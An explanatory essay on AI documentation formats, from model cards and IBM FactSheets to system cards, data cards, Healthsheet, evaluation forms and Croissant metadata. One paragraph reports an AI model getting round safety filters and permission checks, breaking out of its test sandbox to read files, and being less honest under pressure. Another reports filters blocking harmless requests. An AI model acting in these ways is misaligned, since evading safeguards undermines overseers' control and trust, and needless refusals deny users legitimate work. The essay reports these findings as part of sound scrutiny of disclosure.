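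*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to disclose selectively. Like the 2018 paper, it recommends outside audits, and it adds that the sites hosting models could verify what developers write.

### Models with no fixed list of uses

General-purpose models, such as large language models, are harder to document because even an honest and careful creator may not know what to write. Suppose a hospital uses a company's language model to summarise patients' notes, a recruiter uses it to rank job applicants, and a student uses it to practise Portuguese. The recruiter needs results by race and sex. The hospital may care more about patients' ages and illnesses, and about whether the model understands doctors' abbreviations. The student wants to know whether it can distinguish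 Brazilian from European Portuguese. The company can't foresee all of these needs, and a summary or a conversation has no obvious false positives to count.

Mitchell and colleagues let creators define a model's intended use as broadly as they like. For models that don't give yes-or-no answers, they suggest comparing quality scores, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, across groups. Creators using the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) similarly state whether they built the model for specific tasks or "as a general-purpose tool". But a creator who picks the second answer lacks the main basis for choosing groups, metrics and test data in the later sections.

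*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) reports that companies commonly listed a few uses for a model, such as summarising or creative writing, and showed examples of its responses. Such examples can be helpful, but a company that selects only the best ones gives readers a distorted picture.

Anthis and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond a lack of space on the card, because no general-purpose language model can be fair across all its uses. A lender may need to ignore a customer's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. Removing that information from the model to suit the lender would make it worse for the doctor. Different populations also need different tests, and the number of combinations grows very fast. A model card is supposed to fit on two pages, but covering twenty uses, ten languages and 48 groups would require 9,600 separate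 results.

Anthis and colleagues' argument gives a strong reason to distrust any model card that calls a general-purpose model fair without naming a use. They acknowledge that it is not a mathematical proof and that someone might find a definition of fairness that avoids these problems. Narrower results can still be useful, and the researchers recommend evaluating models in specific contexts.

One way to do this is to test a model on many tasks. BIG-bench contains over 200 language tasks and had more than 400 contributors. Another collection, HELM, groups its tests into scenarios, such as answering questions about English news, so readers can look up the scenario closest to their own. But *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* warns that people may struggle to make sense of so many results, and the tests may still not include the recruiter's exact task.

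A more convincing answer is to evaluate the original model, the version that a developer has adapted, and the finished application separately. The hospital's summarising tool has a definite purpose and a known group of patients, so whoever builds it can write an ordinary model card, with results by age and illness. The company that made the original model would report what only it knows, such as how it trained the model. However, this division moves much of the work to the hospital, which may not have enough checked summaries for each group of patients. The hospital's results could also become outdated whenever the company changes the underlying model.

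Interactive model cards would let readers test a model themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggested a slider that would show how error rates change at different thresholds. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* later proposed letting people try their own data and questions, since no creator can anticipate every use. A student could learn a good deal this way in ten minutes. It would be riskier for a recruiter, because a difference between groups might appear only over hundreds of applications, and a few reassuring trials could give false confidence.

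Chae and colleagues concentrate on information that matters for every use of a model. They focus on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify beyond the creator's control. They propose a "safety card" that would record how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse and which other models influenced it, for example by generating its training data or judging its answers during training. They criticise existing cards for vague warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what was tested. Developers of large commercial models have partly moved in a similar direction with system cards, which cover a whole deployed system and its safeguards.

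The original headings remain in use for general-purpose models, though creators do not always answer the detailed questions beneath them. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), the card for Meta's language model Llama 2 includes most of the main categories from the 2018 paper but leaves several more specific questions unanswered. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example with explicit sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias.

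Even a detailed list of out-of-scope uses is only advice. Someone who downloads an open-weight model under a standard open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, generally has permission to use it for anything. Chae and colleagues give the example of Alibaba's Qwen models, which have a published usage policy that does not appear in their model cards. Most of the models also have an Apache licence that conflicts with such restrictions. Chae and colleagues therefore propose writing the restrictions into the licence itself. This would give a creator a legal claim against someone who ignored them, but violations are difficult to detect once a model is running on somebody else's computer.

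## FactSheets and system cards for whole AI services

People who buy an AI service rarely deal with a model on its own. The service may combine several models with filters, stored data and rules about who can do what. A model card covers only one model, while FactSheets and system cards describe the whole service. IBM researchers proposed the FactSheet in 2018. Meta and OpenAI both published documents they called system cards in 2022, though they came to use the term for very different things.

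### Why IBM documented the service

In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) expanded the proposal by Hind and colleagues and explained why they chose to document services instead of models. Developers send requests to a service and build on its responses, so they never handle the models and datasets inside it. A service's makers are mostly data scientists, but its buyers tend to be software developers, who may not know how to judge a model. Safe components can also form an unsafe system, and a careful designer can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components.

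Their speech translation service, which has a separate recogniser, translator and synthesiser, shows how this can happen. If a patient uses it to tell a doctor, "I can't take penicillin," the recogniser might transcribe "can't" as "can", an error in one word out of four. The translator would then translate the wrong sentence perfectly, and the synthesiser would read it out clearly. Model cards for these two components could truthfully report excellent results, yet the components make the mistake harder to notice because the doctor no longer hears the mumbled word.

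A service using the same recogniser could be much safer if the software repeated each sentence to the patient for confirmation before translating it. That step would not appear on any of the three models' cards.

A supplier still needs information about the components, some of which may come from other companies. Arnold and colleagues suggest including the components' own FactSheets in the FactSheet for the whole service. They expect market pressure to make component makers cooperate, just as large retailers already make demands of their suppliers. A small company that uses a large company's speech recogniser would have much less influence.

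### Declarations and certificates

The FactSheet is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier tests its own product and gives written assurance that it meets a stated standard or regulation. For a certificate, an independent body does the testing or checks the evidence.

Arnold and colleagues describe certification as mandatory and declarations as often voluntary, but their own examples don't divide so neatly:

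| | The supplier tests | An outsider tests |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | FactSheets | The National Parenting Center's Seal of Approval for children's products |
| Compulsory | Declarations for many American consumer goods | Laboratory tests of children's products |

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public writes its own account of its finances and risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission examines it and expects corrections. A similar arrangement could suit AI services, since a reviewer can spot a missing or contradictory answer without repeating every test.

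There were no standards to conform to, so a FactSheet was a long list of answers. Arnold and colleagues hoped suppliers would still provide FactSheets to win customers' trust, and that customers would eventually expect them as they expect Energy Star labels on appliances. They cite the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad won't pay extra for quality, so the good products leave the market. They expected certification to follow only for regulated businesses, the public sector and services where mistakes are most dangerous.

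### A fingerprint service that doesn't exist

A FactSheet has five groups of questions, the last of which covers provenance, or "lineage" as Arnold and colleagues call it. They answered the questions in all five groups for an invented company, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services, which checks whether a fingerprint belongs to the expected person.

| Group | What the supplier describes | Answers for the fingerprint service, shortened |
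|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Uses, customers, past applications, the development team | Controls doors at call centres and banks; no experts in the field took part |
| Performance | Test data, methods, results, speed, whether outsiders can repeat the tests | Average matching time of 0.44 seconds; no outside tests so far |
| Safety | Possible harms, consent, redress, explanations, fairness, changes over time | Works less well for children and manual workers; no means of redress |
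| Security | Attacks, misuse, storage of customers' data | Passed tests of two kinds of attack; unsuitable for investigating crimes |
| Lineage | Training data, training methods, updates | Public fingerprint databases; training methods "Proprietary" |

Many of these questions make sense only for a running service, such as how quickly it responds, whether it retrains itself on customers' data, and what the supplier will do after a security breach. Suppliers may answer "Proprietary" to anything they want to keep secret. Arnold and colleagues want software to fill in nearly the whole document as developers build the service. They also want each FactSheet to be permanent, so that a supplier could add test results but never remove any, and would issue a new version whenever the service changed.

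The performance figures are useful once a reader works out what they mean. When the service is set to accept no more than 1% of false matches, it rejects 6.0% of genuine fingerprints. At a stricter setting, which accepted no false matches in the test, it rejects 12.4%. If those rates held at a call centre with 500 employees, the stricter setting would turn away 62 people on their first attempt each morning instead of 30.

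Other answers in this invented example have gaps that would worry a careful buyer, who would have to notice them alone. The company knows that manual work wears down fingerprints, but it tested fairness on its own employees and other office workers in the building, so the test was unlikely to detect that problem. One public database, FVC2002, appears in both the training data and the test data. The company refers to a held-out portion, but a buyer can't tell whether it kept that portion out of training. When asked for the date of the last update, the company answers "Proprietary", although it has already given the date as 12 April 2010.

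### Should somebody else choose the tests?

Arnold and colleagues wanted standard tests so that suppliers couldn't pick flattering ones. A supplier can make a service look more accurate than it is, without misreporting any result, by publishing only its best score. If a service is right 90% of the time and its supplier tries it on ten test sets of 200 examples each, the best of the ten scores will be about 93% on average, through luck alone.

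The paper's other fictional company, which detects trending topics on social media, is a milder example of this. It publishes yearly results for a set of popular topics. These are probably easier to detect than obscure ones, and only customers can test the service on anything else.

A fixed set of tests also helps readers notice missing results. The fingerprint company lists the six measures from the FVC2002 competition but gives results for only five. It omits the share of genuine fingerprints rejected when the service accepts at most 0.1% of false ones, which may be the figure a bank most needs.

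But if a test is fixed in advance and public, a supplier can train its service on the answers or adjust it until the score looks good. Keeping the test data secret would prevent this, but someone other than the supplier would have to hold the data and run the test. Fixed tests were supposed to make such third-party testing unnecessary. Arnold and colleagues are right that suppliers shouldn't choose the measures, but standard measures don't remove the need for an outside tester, at least where a bad service could do serious harm.

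In 2020 IBM researchers launched AI FactSheets 360, a website with example FactSheets and a method for writing them. IBM later included "AI Factsheets" in the software, now called watsonx.governance, that it sells to companies for overseeing their models. The software records facts automatically as a team develops and tests a model, much as Arnold and colleagues wanted. These records mainly help a company's own staff keep track of its models, whereas the original FactSheet was for customers of a finished service.

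### System cards at Meta and OpenAI

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for Instagram's feed ranking, which ranks unseen posts from the accounts a person follows by likely interest. Meta's reason for going beyond model cards resembles IBM's. The same image classifier might help one system remove harmful pictures and another recommend pictures people will like, so describing the classifier alone would not explain either system.

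Meta wanted both ordinary users and experts to understand its system cards. It recognised that its systems change constantly, that one card may not be accurate for everybody because it tries out new features on some users, and that too much detail could help people manipulate the system. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced 22 cards that describe how each system ranks content, some of the predictions behind the ranking, and the settings people can change.

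Even a card for a whole system has a limited scope. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from accounts a person follows. The suggested posts and advertisements in the same feed come from other AI systems, which the card doesn't describe. To find out why a particular post appeared, a user must first work out which system selected it.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy*, used the same name for a record of an auditor's findings rather than a supplier's own declaration. The cards were meant for algorithms that affect people's lives, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The auditor would check a system against 56 criteria covering its data, model, code and overall operation. A community advisory board helped develop and validate the scheme.

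OpenAI also began using the term in 2022, in a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2. In the GPT-4 card of March 2023, the company reported that more than 50 outside experts had tried to find dangerous behaviour in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes itself as a detailed report of the company's work to understand and reduce the model's risks. The main purpose is no longer to explain to users how the product works.

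The word "system" still fits some of these documents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a product that can operate a web browser, run programs and read a customer's files on services such as Google Drive, and describes safeguards specific to that product. But most cards accompany the release of a new language model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists many system cards and one "model card", which is for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI seems to have kept the older name for a model with a single, narrow job.

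The change in meaning probably reflects the change in products. People who use a ranked feed want to know why they see a certain post. A general-purpose language model has no single process like this to explain, and its makers and critics worry more about what it might do or help someone else do.

### Two cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has about 210 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and has more than 70 pages, with its assessment of dangerous capabilities starting on page 71. Both companies released newer models in November, but these two cards are convenient to compare. The table compares them with the nine sections of the original model card, and the OpenAI column covers the sections of OpenAI's card before the capability assessment.

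| Model-card section | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Two configurations of one model; text output; knowledge up to June 2026 | A safety overview and a short section on data and training |
| Intended use | General use for Fable; prohibited uses are in a separate policy | No separate heading |
| Factors | Mainly types of request, tools and safeguards; also languages | Mainly types of request and attack; also users under 18 |
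| Metrics | Different for each test | Different for each test |
| Evaluation data | Dozens of public and private tests | Public tests such as HealthBench, and OpenAI's own |
| Training data | Less than a page | About a page |
| Quantitative analyses | Most of the card, but only about three pages on social stereotypes and two on languages | Most of the card, but no heading for results by sex, race or language |
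| Ethical considerations | Long sections on misuse, the model's behaviour and its possible welfare | Long sections on safety, the model's behaviour and how well people can monitor it |
| Caveats and recommendations | Spread through the card, with a section on the reliability of the behaviour tests | Spread through the card |

Anthropic's longest section, at about 49 pages, covers "alignment", or whether the model behaves as its developers intend. About 31 pages cover catastrophic risks. Anthropic concludes there that the model could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Another 14 pages cover cybersecurity. The 2018 template, whose examples were a smile detector and a filter for rude comments, included none of these subjects.

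The companies also report what their models did outside planned tests, and they include findings that a document written purely for marketing would leave out. During Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its restricted test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity but still disclosed it. The company also admits that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors.

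The system cards also include results from outside evaluators. The non-profit METR tested Anthropic's model for its ability to speed up AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested OpenAI's. But the cards are still supplier's declarations, because the companies write them and decide what the results mean, and Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself.

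The original model card template asked for at least a breakdown of training data by group, but descriptions of training data in system cards have shrunk to a few general sentences. Anthropic says it used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It describes how its web crawler respects website owners' instructions, but not how much data came from each kind of source or whose writing it contains. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly lists public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of Anthropic's November card, found no meaningful change in the card's training summary from earlier editions.

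Reporting of results by group has also worsened. The three pages on stereotypes in Anthropic's card cover a question-answering test that measures whether a model relies on social prejudices. The test is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes for some users than for others. The two pages on languages come closer to showing this. Anthis and colleagues are right that a general-purpose model has too many uses for a full breakdown, but that doesn't explain why a card with 27 pages on the model's possible welfare leaves out, for example, how well the model understands people who write in a second language.

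### The service still matters

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate IBM's argument for documenting services. They are the same model, with the same weights, so an ordinary model card could not distinguish them. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted organisations access to Mythos with fewer restrictions. The difference matters a great deal to a security company, because Fable may block some of its work. Anthropic reports that Fable's filters still block some harmless requests, and do so more often than the filters on its Claude Opus 5 model.

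This also makes the card harder to read. Anthropic tested Mythos in some sections and Fable in others, and labels which model it tested. A customer who can buy only Fable has to check the label before relying on any number. One passage also says Mythos has more permissive safeguards, while another says it has none.

Developers now decide which results count as dangerous, which is a new form of the old problem of choosing tests. Anthropic tested a version of its model without safeguards by having it run simulated influence campaigns. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company then classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had raised them before the test. Mowshowitz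 makes a similar complaint about the November card's biology section, asking what higher score would have crossed the threshold. He thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions, but describes its process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes".

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic keeps its cards as permanently as Arnold and colleagues wanted. OpenAI revised the behaviour section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* six days after publication, according to the card's change log. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had constructed after training and expanded the limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days of publishing it in June. The errors included several charts labelled with the wrong configuration. Dated corrections are much better than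 silent ones, but a buyer who relied on the original text would also need the old version, which a FactSheet's rules would have preserved.

### Does a 210-page card help anybody choose?

A long system card is arguably still useful, because nobody has to read all of it. Anthropic begins with a four-page summary, and OpenAI's *Safety Overview* gives numbered findings and a link to the full card. A company that wants an AI agent to browse the web can go straight to Anthropic's pages on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or document. Those pages report results separately for coding, computer use and browsing. A two-page card would not have room for this detail, and a single average would hide differences that matter to the buyer.

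Other people also read the cards on buyers' behalf. Mowshowitz reviews each major one at length, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) is a one-minute article on the risk ratings in OpenAI's November card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, his review of Anthropic's 319-page June card, Mowshowitz writes that at some point he has to skip things. In *GPT-5.6*, he writes that OpenAI's shorter cards are a light read by his standards but lack a lot of what Anthropic includes.

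The case against is stronger for an ordinary buyer, and length is only part of it. A hospital choosing between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra can find results for HealthBench, a test of health-related conversations, in both cards, but not how often either model leaves a drug out of a patient's summary. For most other subjects, the companies ran different tests, so the two cards can't be compared line by line. A template is supposed to let readers find the same information in the same place, but the order can differ even between one company's cards. OpenAI put the capability assessment near the end of its September card, but near the front of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

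Much of what a buyer wants to know first is in the advertising instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and reports a speed increase of up to 30%. The original model card put a model's recommended uses next to its error rates so that a buyer would see both.

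System cards now seem most useful to researchers, regulators and anybody investigating an accident. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that much of the content needs to be there in case something goes wrong, which is a good reason to keep the long document. But companies could also publish a two-page card for buyers, with recommended uses, results by language, common failures and the kinds of harmless requests their filters tend to block. Anthropic's 210-page system card already contains much of the material for one.

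## Data cards, specialised forms and machine-readable records

A data card is a structured summary of a dataset that lets readers see the main facts at a glance and find more detail if they need it. Google developed the format because the people who decide whether to use a dataset include engineers, lawyers and managers, and few of them want to read the same document from start to finish.

### Google's data cards

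Google released its first data card with part of Open Images, its large public collection of labelled photographs. The card covered photographs that users of a Google app had donated. Batra and Barnes (2018) had announced these in *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended* as a way to make Open Images more geographically diverse, although a large majority came from India. In early 2020 Gebru and colleagues described the card as "a lightweight version of a datasheet".

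Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe the later, more extensive version in *Data Cards*. Over two years, they worked with 12 teams at their company to produce 22 cards and a template covering 31 themes. They also brought together 30 experts who create, use or review datasets. None of the experts could name an example of excellent documentation, but they quickly thought of bad ones.

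The basic unit of a card is a block, which has a title, a question and a space for the answer. Related blocks sit in a row, and the answers become more detailed from left to right. Pushkarna and colleagues name the three levels of detail after optical instruments. Here is how they would cover sensitive personal characteristics:

| Level | Question, shortened | Usual form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
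| Telescope | Does the dataset contain any, such as race or age? | Ticked boxes |
| Periscope | Did the creators collect each one deliberately? | Short descriptions, numbers or charts |
| Microscope | Why did they include it, and how might that affect use? | Paragraphs of explanation |

Unlike a data card, a datasheet has no separate levels of detail, so a manager has to read the same answers as an engineer. A card's ticked boxes also make it easier to search and compare. But a card can be longer than a datasheet, since answering three questions on each of its 31 themes would produce 93 answers, compared with 50 in a datasheet.

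Pushkarna and colleagues found that the telescope questions were the easiest to answer but relatively unhelpful. Creators struggled most with the microscope questions, which required them to explain things they knew but had never written down. Those answers helped both creators and readers judge risks.

One sample data card covers MIAP, a set of 100,000 photographs from Open Images. Annotators drew a box around each person, or around groups of five or more, and recorded the gender and age range that people appeared to have. The labels were meant to let researchers check whether software that detects people works equally well for different demographic groups. The card lists gender and age classification as unsafe uses because the labels record an annotator's impression rather than people's gender identity or actual age.

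Reviewers inside the company who read a draft asked why nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The MIAP team investigated and added a section on box size. Almost half of the boxes with neither an age nor a gender label covered less than 1% of the picture, so many of the people were probably too small to judge.

A second team spent about 20 hours on a card for a set of biographies meant for testing translation software. Writing the card led the team to reconsider how it had selected the data, which delayed the project. This is some evidence for the claim by Gebru and colleagues that documentation makes creators think, but it is anecdotal and comes from the people who designed the cards.

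Other teams put less thought into their data cards. Many copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, and the copied answers were sometimes wrong for the new data. Some wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend that software fill in the statistics, which it does more accurately than people, and that people write the explanations.

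### CrowdWorkSheets for annotation

The datasheet has one question about who collected the data and what they were paid. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) has 25 questions about annotation alone, for datasets labelled by online crowdworkers.

| Stage | Number of questions | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the task | 5 | Which parts of the task are subjective? |
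| Choosing annotators | 6 | Do they include people from the communities a model may affect? |
| Choosing a platform | 5 | How much did annotators earn? |
| Analysing the answers | 4 | How do individual answers relate to the final labels? |
| Release and maintenance | 5 | Can annotators withdraw their data later? |

Dataset creators often treat annotators as interchangeable, which is the problem CrowdWorkSheets was designed to address. They choose people by their past accuracy, collect several answers for each example and publish the majority view. Suppose nine annotators judge whether a message is sexual harassment, and the three women say yes while the six men say no. The published label will be "no", and people who download the dataset won't know that all the women disagreed. A creator who used CrowdWorkSheets would have to state whether they had looked for such patterns, and could publish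 the individual answers.

Working conditions are the other concern. Díaz and colleagues cite surveys in which crowdworkers earned a median wage of roughly $2 an hour, and 94% of workers in one survey had done work that was rejected or unpaid. Unclear instructions often caused the rejections. Pay also matters to people who use the labels, because workers who earn very little per item have a strong reason to rush.

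Díaz and colleagues filled in the form for an imaginary set of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. The imaginary team recruits annotators who have experienced online harassment. It decides in advance that certain tweets are unambiguously toxic, and excludes anyone who doesn't label them that way. A careful reader can tell from this that the labels reflect a chosen point of view. The exclusions also remove some disagreement before the team measures it, so the annotators will seem to agree more than a broader group would. To notice this, the reader has to compare answers from two parts of the form.

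### Healthsheet for medical data

Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues adapted the datasheet for medicine in *Healthsheet* (2022) after interviewing 21 experts, including doctors, lawyers and engineers. Most of their additions deal with problems that a general form would miss or cover in a single line.

| Added questions | Problem they address |
|---|---|
| Versions and relabelled copies | Hospitals and health apps keep adding records, and other researchers add labels for new tasks |
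| Who could take part | A phone-based study of multiple sclerosis may exclude patients with tremors or poor eyesight |
| Who recorded race, sex and age, and how | "Sex" may mean sex at birth or a patient's own description of their gender |
| Equipment | Different scanners and phones produce different data |
| Definitions behind the labels | Doctors may define a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, and the choice affects who counts |
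| Confounding factors | One machine may have recorded the ill patients and another the healthy ones |

Confounding factors are particularly easy to miss. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else in the radiology department, a model could learn to recognise the portable machine's pictures and score well without learning anything about disease. It would then fail at a hospital with only one machine. A datasheet could list both machines accurately without revealing that the machine used correlates with the diagnosis. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) cites research on pneumonia detectors that could fail at new hospitals because of how the original data was collected.

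The experts disagreed about whether to ask for the demographics of the people who made the dataset. Supporters of the question worried that research teams neglect diseases that affect people unlike themselves. Sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people, gets much less funding than cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people. One interviewee objected that a cystic fibrosis dataset would still be a cystic fibrosis dataset whoever made it. That is right for someone choosing data, but a funder looking for neglected diseases might find this information useful. Rostamzadeh and colleagues kept the question and added one about the team's expertise.

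They then tried to complete the form for three public datasets they had not created. The answers were scattered across websites, code repositories, research papers and news articles. For Floodlight, a collection of smartphone tests for multiple sclerosis, they could only assume that the drug company Roche had paid for it. Even for MIMIC-III, a well-documented set of hospital records, they found no explanation of how the hospital had obtained some measurements. The datasheet for BookCorpus had similar gaps.

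### Forms for evaluations

Model cards and system cards contain test results, but usually little information about the tests. In late 2025, two groups proposed forms to fill this gap. An Eval Factsheet describes one test, regardless of which models it is used on, while an EvalCard describes one model's results across many tests.

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) were concerned that two tests described as measuring "reasoning" could measure incompatible things. Their form has 27 questions about who made a test, what it measures, what data it contains, how it works and how reliable it is. Unlike a datasheet, it has fields for who or what judges the answers, how much the wording of a question affects the score, and whether models may have seen the test during training.

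These details can change what a score means. According to the factsheet for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the formatting of the instructions affects performance by 10%. A gap of a few points between two models might therefore come from formatting. MT-Bench, a test of conversation, uses the language model GPT-4 as its judge. Bordes and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgements matched human preferences 80% of the time and favoured certain styles of writing.

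*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and sorts complaints about evaluation reports into three groups. Reports often left out details that other researchers needed to repeat a test. Readers had trouble finding or understanding the results. Developers gave too little evidence about risks and no clear way to dispute their claims. An EvalCard therefore lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested, and gives the test, scoring method and prompt style for each result. It also has space for safety tests and for risk assessments by outsiders.

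Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents:

| Model | What they found | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B Instruct) | Scoring methods and prompts for most results, after checking several sources | Separate safety scores: six tests appeared only as one average, 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Training in 119 languages, but tests in only 63 | Any safety results, and many scoring methods |
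| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Scores on 13 tests | Any safety results, and the scoring method and prompt for all 13 |

A developer who needs one of Qwen's other languages would learn from the card that a claim about training is not a test result. But the cards mark everything missing from the public documents as "N.A", so readers can't tell whether nobody ran a test or the company kept the result private. Readers of data cards had asked for this distinction, among others, and only the model's developer could supply it.

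### Hugging Face cards and Croissant

All these forms are mostly prose. Jain and colleagues object that software has trouble reading such documents, so search engines can't use them to find data and programs can't use them to load it.

Cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, combine fixed fields with prose. Each card is a text file that also serves as the front page of a dataset or model. Its metadata header has fields such as licence, language, task and, for datasets, size range, which the site's search filters use. Below the header is a prose description, for which Hugging Face recommends headings similar to those of a datasheet. Creators can leave much of it blank.

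Croissant is a common format for such records, which different sites and programs can share. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, built it on Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already use to recognise web content. They illustrate its four layers with PASS, a large collection of images:

| Layer | What it describes | Example from PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The dataset as a whole | Name, description and the licence "cc-by-4.0" |
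| Resources | The files | An archive of images and a table of details about them |
| Structure | How the files fit together | Each image matched to its row in the table |
| Semantics | What the values mean | Two columns marked as latitude and longitude |

Unlike a library catalogue, a Croissant record has lower layers that describe the files precisely. A program can therefore download the images, match them to their details and pass them to standard machine-learning software with a few lines of code.

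By 2024 Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML together described more than 400,000 datasets in Croissant, and Google's dataset search engine had a filter for them. The three sites created the records mainly by converting information they already held, so uploaders did not have to write them. In 2025 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made a Croissant file compulsory for new datasets submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track.

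Akhtar and colleagues had nine volunteers write Croissant records for ten well-known datasets, and concluded that the format was understandable and complete. But the volunteers came from Croissant's development community and had experience in fields such as data documentation, so the study shows little about how an ordinary uploader would manage.

The basic format covers little of what datasheets were invented to document. Jain and colleagues therefore designed an extension, Croissant-RAI (short for "responsible AI"). It adds fields for how creators collected and labelled the data, who the annotators were, what the data is for and what its limitations are. It also covers personal information and details that a company's lawyers might need.

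### Running a search

Here is an invented record in simplified form:

```
name:         Market Stalls
licence:      CC BY 4.0
images:       140,000
language:     English, Yoruba
source:       Photographs by volunteers in Lagos
purpose:      Recognising goods on sale
limitations:  Volunteers chose the busiest stalls. Do not use
              to estimate traders' incomes. Traders agreed to
              research use only.
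```

A developer wants datasets whose licence permits commercial use and which have more than 100,000 images. The search might be:

```
licence in COMMERCIAL_LICENCES and images > 100000
```

The record contains the licence's name but not its terms, so the program first needs a list of licences that allow commercial use. CC BY 4.0 is on the list because it requires only that users give credit and indicate any changes. The program then compares 140,000 with 100,000. Both conditions are met, so it returns Market Stalls.

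The result is correct but could badly mislead the developer. The licence covers copyright in the photographs, but the traders, who may be recognisable, agreed only to research. A lender who wanted to estimate traders' incomes would also get this dataset, despite the explicit warning. If the creator had left the licence field empty, the program would have excluded the dataset, even if the description permitted commercial use.

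### What fits in a field

A fixed field works well when different people would fill it in the same way. Licence, size, language and source seem to meet this test, and a language code such as "yo" for Yoruba usually does. The reason for collecting the data and the uses to avoid need explanation. But the MIAP card shows that even the simple entries can be complicated:

| Information | Short entry | What the rest of the card adds |
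|---|---|---|
| Licence | CC BY-SA 4.0 | The annotations have a different licence, CC BY 4.0. The images are listed separately as CC BY 2.0, which Google doesn't guarantee |
| Size | 100,000 images | They contain 454,331 boxes, of which almost 100,000 are new |
| Source | Open Images V6 | A random sample of pictures already labelled as containing a person |
| Purpose | Research | Testing whether software detects people equally well across groups |
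| Unsafe uses | Gender and age classification | The labels record annotators' impressions |

The contradiction about the licence matters because "SA" means that anyone who publishes an adapted version must do so on the same terms. A program that read only the short entry would give a company the wrong answer. MIAP also would not appear in the developer's search for more than 100,000 images, because it has exactly that number, though it has over four times as many labelled boxes.

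Size also depends on the date. Batra and Barnes announced the donated photographs in 2018 as a set of more than 478,000, while Google's *Open Images Dataset V7* page lists over 382,000. A size field could hold either number, but it would not record what happened to the other 96,000 or so photographs.

### Do standard fields help or harm?

Standard fields are useful mainly because of scale. A person who spent one minute on each of 400,000 records would need more than three years of full-time work to read them all. A program that searches the fields needs only seconds to find the few dozen worth reading. It can also count the datasets in Yoruba or list every record with no licence. Without fields, developers would probably choose datasets they had already heard of.

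The objection is that fields make the easy facts prominent and leave out the judgement. Pushkarna and colleagues' experience supports this, since the tick-box questions were the least useful. The convenience of Croissant may make the problem worse, because a developer can search for a dataset, download it and start training without opening its page. Developers once had to visit the page to work out how the files fitted together, and might have seen a warning there.

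Defenders of Croissant can fairly answer the charge that the format has no room for judgement, because the extension has a field for limitations and the warning is recorded there. But the warning is still prose, so a search program can tell that Market Stalls has an entry under "limitations" but not that the entry rules out a lender's project. Language models can now read such entries and compare them with a developer's plans, which weakens the old complaint that prose is useless to machines, though they can't recover a warning that the creator never wrote.

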